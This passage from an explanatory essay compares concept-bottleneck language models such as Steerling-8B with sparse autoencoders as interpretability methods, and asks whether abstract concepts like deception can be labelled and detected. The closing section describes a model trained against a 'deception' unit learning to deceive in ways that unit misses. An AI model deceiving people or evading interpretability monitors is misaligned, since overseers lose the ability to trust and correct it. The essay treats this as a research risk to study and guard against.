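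The remainder can also change which word the model writes, even though the concepts contribute 84% on average. Suppose the concepts add 5.0 to the score for "safe" and 4.8 to the score for "unsafe", and the remainder adds 0.5 and 0.9. The model writes "unsafe", by 5.7 to 5.5. The concepts supplied 84% of the score for "unsafe", but without the remainder the model would have written "safe". Guide Labs found that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several standard tests, so such cases may be uncommon on those tests.

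| | Sun and colleagues: classifying | Sun and colleagues: writing | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | RoBERTa-base | Llama3-8B | 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch |
| Named concepts | 208–476 per dataset | The dataset's categories, up to 14 | 33,732 |
| Source of the concepts | ChatGPT | Existing labels | Clusters of machine-made tags, plus fixed lists |
| Performance | 0.6 points lower to 0.3 higher | Less fluent on three of four datasets | Within about 10% of similar models trained with 2–16 times the computation |
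| Output through named concepts | All of it, by design | Part of it | Part of the 84% that passes through all concepts |
| Who measured | The developers, with paid raters for the explanations | The developers | The developers, with human raters for the concept names |

The comparison with similar models can't separate the effect of the concept layer on performance from the effect of less training. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computation, and report that the layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with scale. If independent researchers confirm this, it will be good evidence against the claim that using human concepts must make a large model much worse. It would not show that those concepts explain the model, because the 100,000 unlabelled concepts and the remainder are included to represent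 whatever the named concepts leave out.

### Do the names fit?

The best evidence that Steerling's concept names make sense comes from human raters. They tried to name each concept after seeing only words that were unusually common in passages labelled with it. In 55% of 303 responses, they found a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found the words incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the machine-made names scored about as well as human names or better, and both scored far better than names taken from related concepts.

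These results concern the labelled passages, not the model's own concept values. A unit called "sports" could fit its label well and also carry hidden information about gender, an example of leakage that Madsen and colleagues themselves give. Guide Labs reports that the model ranks a passage with a named concept above one without it 96.2% of the time. If the reference labels came from the network that labelled the training text, this score partly measures how well the model agrees with that network.

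An online discussion of the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the worry that training the concept values to match labels could make the model look interpretable without those concepts causing its decisions. The concepts do affect the output, since it is a sum of contributions, but the layers before the concept layer could compute an answer in some other way and then translate it into concepts. The explanation "It wrote 'unsafe' because the concept of structural damage was active" would then be true of the last step but would explain little about how the model reached its judgement. Madsen and colleagues claim only to offer a guarantee about specified questions, not an account of the whole network.

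Outsiders can test some of this because Guide Labs has released the model's weights. Repeating the training would be harder, since the release did not include the training code.

### Naming features after training

Sparse autoencoders work in the opposite order. Researchers start with a finished model, find recurring patterns in its activations and name them afterwards. For an activation vector $h$, the autoencoder computes a list of features $f$ and uses them to rebuild the vector:

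$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat h = W_2 f + b_2$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. In a large language model, researchers found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and behaviour relevant to safety.

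This approach doesn't restrict the model and needs no list of concepts, so it could in principle pick up a pattern like the one in the forged signs, but it can't supply a word for it. It also leaves an unexplained remainder, $h - \hat h$, and the features are not part of the model's own computation. To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature, put the altered activations back into the model and see whether the output changes.

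Madsen and colleagues cite a more serious problem, which Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2026. Autoencoders that started from different random weights found different features in the same model, and partly random autoencoders matched fully trained ones in some probing and editing tests. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells an alternative. But the result resembles the finding that random directions can make a post-hoc bottleneck accurate, and autoencoder features need the same check, a comparison with features that have no meaning.

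Steerling's 100,000 unlabelled concepts are much closer to these features than to "red" in a concept bottleneck, but the model uses them directly to produce its output. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that some of them pick out British spelling, typing errors, broken characters and the word "you" in six languages. People recognise these concepts easily, though nobody had listed them in advance, so a fixed vocabulary misses some concepts only because its designers forgot them. The examples can't show how many of the other concepts have no name, because the paper would include only those that people could interpret.

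### Do better models become harder to understand?

Madsen and colleagues report that, with more computation, their models trained with a concept layer predicted the named concepts more accurately and sent less of the output through the remainder. This is the opposite of what the vocabulary objection suggests, which is that models should become harder to describe as they improve. However, these are the company's own measures, and they do not test whether people understand the model.

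*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested people's understanding of features from six vision transformers, collecting more than 15,000 responses. One task measured whether people could tell where in an image a feature would respond, and the other whether they could tell what it represented. People did worse on both tasks with large general-purpose models than with models of the same size trained on labelled categories. Across the models, though, people's scores did not correlate with the models' performance on any of the tasks examined. Features were easier to understand if they responded to small regions and if the model grouped things in the same broad categories as people do.

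This supports part of the objection, since training that produced more capable models also produced features people found harder to interpret. But greater capability didn't by itself predict worse interpretability scores, which counts against a simple trade-off. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, suggests that a model can be both capable and interpretable.

In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that image researchers have put too much effort into explanation methods and too little into finding out which models people can understand. They want independent evaluators to measure this, instead of experts who may only confirm what they expect. By that standard, a concept layer is promising, but including one doesn't show that people understand the model.

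### From "red" to "deception"

"Red" has a physical basis, almost anyone can label it, and a researcher can repaint an object to see whether the network's value for red changes. Deception has none of these advantages. An engineer who says "the bridge is safe" is lying if she has seen the cracks and mistaken if she hasn't, so anyone labelling the statement has to consider what she believes and what she wants the listener to believe.

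Some concepts lie between these extremes. Sun and colleagues built a chatbot with a unit that recognised harmful requests in 99.96% of test cases, but such requests can often be recognised from their wording. False statements, which Goodfire studied, are closer to deception. A checker can compare a statement with the facts, but this doesn't show whether a false statement was a deception or a mistake.

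Large concept lists don't solve this problem. Only eight of Steerling's 33,732 labels concern AI alignment, and a language model assigned them by picking the categories relevant to each passage from a fixed list. A "deception" label assigned this way would probably mark passages *about* deception, such as detective stories and news of fraud. The unit for that label could detect the subject perfectly and still fail to activate when the model itself misled someone.

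Researchers could create better examples of deception by giving a model a fact and instructing it to mislead a user about that fact. They would then know the right label, and could keep the wording the same while changing only what the model had been told, much as they could change a square's colour but keep its shape. But deception on instruction may look different inside the model from deception without instruction, just as a direction for red learned from cars may not work for birds.

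Methods for checking simple concepts such as colour and shape carry over to more abstract concepts better than the results do. Researchers can still vary one property at a time, look for leakage, compare a concept with random directions and test it in unfamiliar settings. But they can't assume that a network that learned "red" from a few labels would learn "deception" as easily.

Training can also reward a model for hiding deception, which rarely happens with colour. The nine-image task, for example, doesn't reward a network for hiding that it has detected red. But if misleading people earns a model a better score, and its designers penalise the unit labelled "deception", the model may learn to deceive in ways the unit doesn't detect. As a safeguard, Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability methods in training and keeping a different set for testing.
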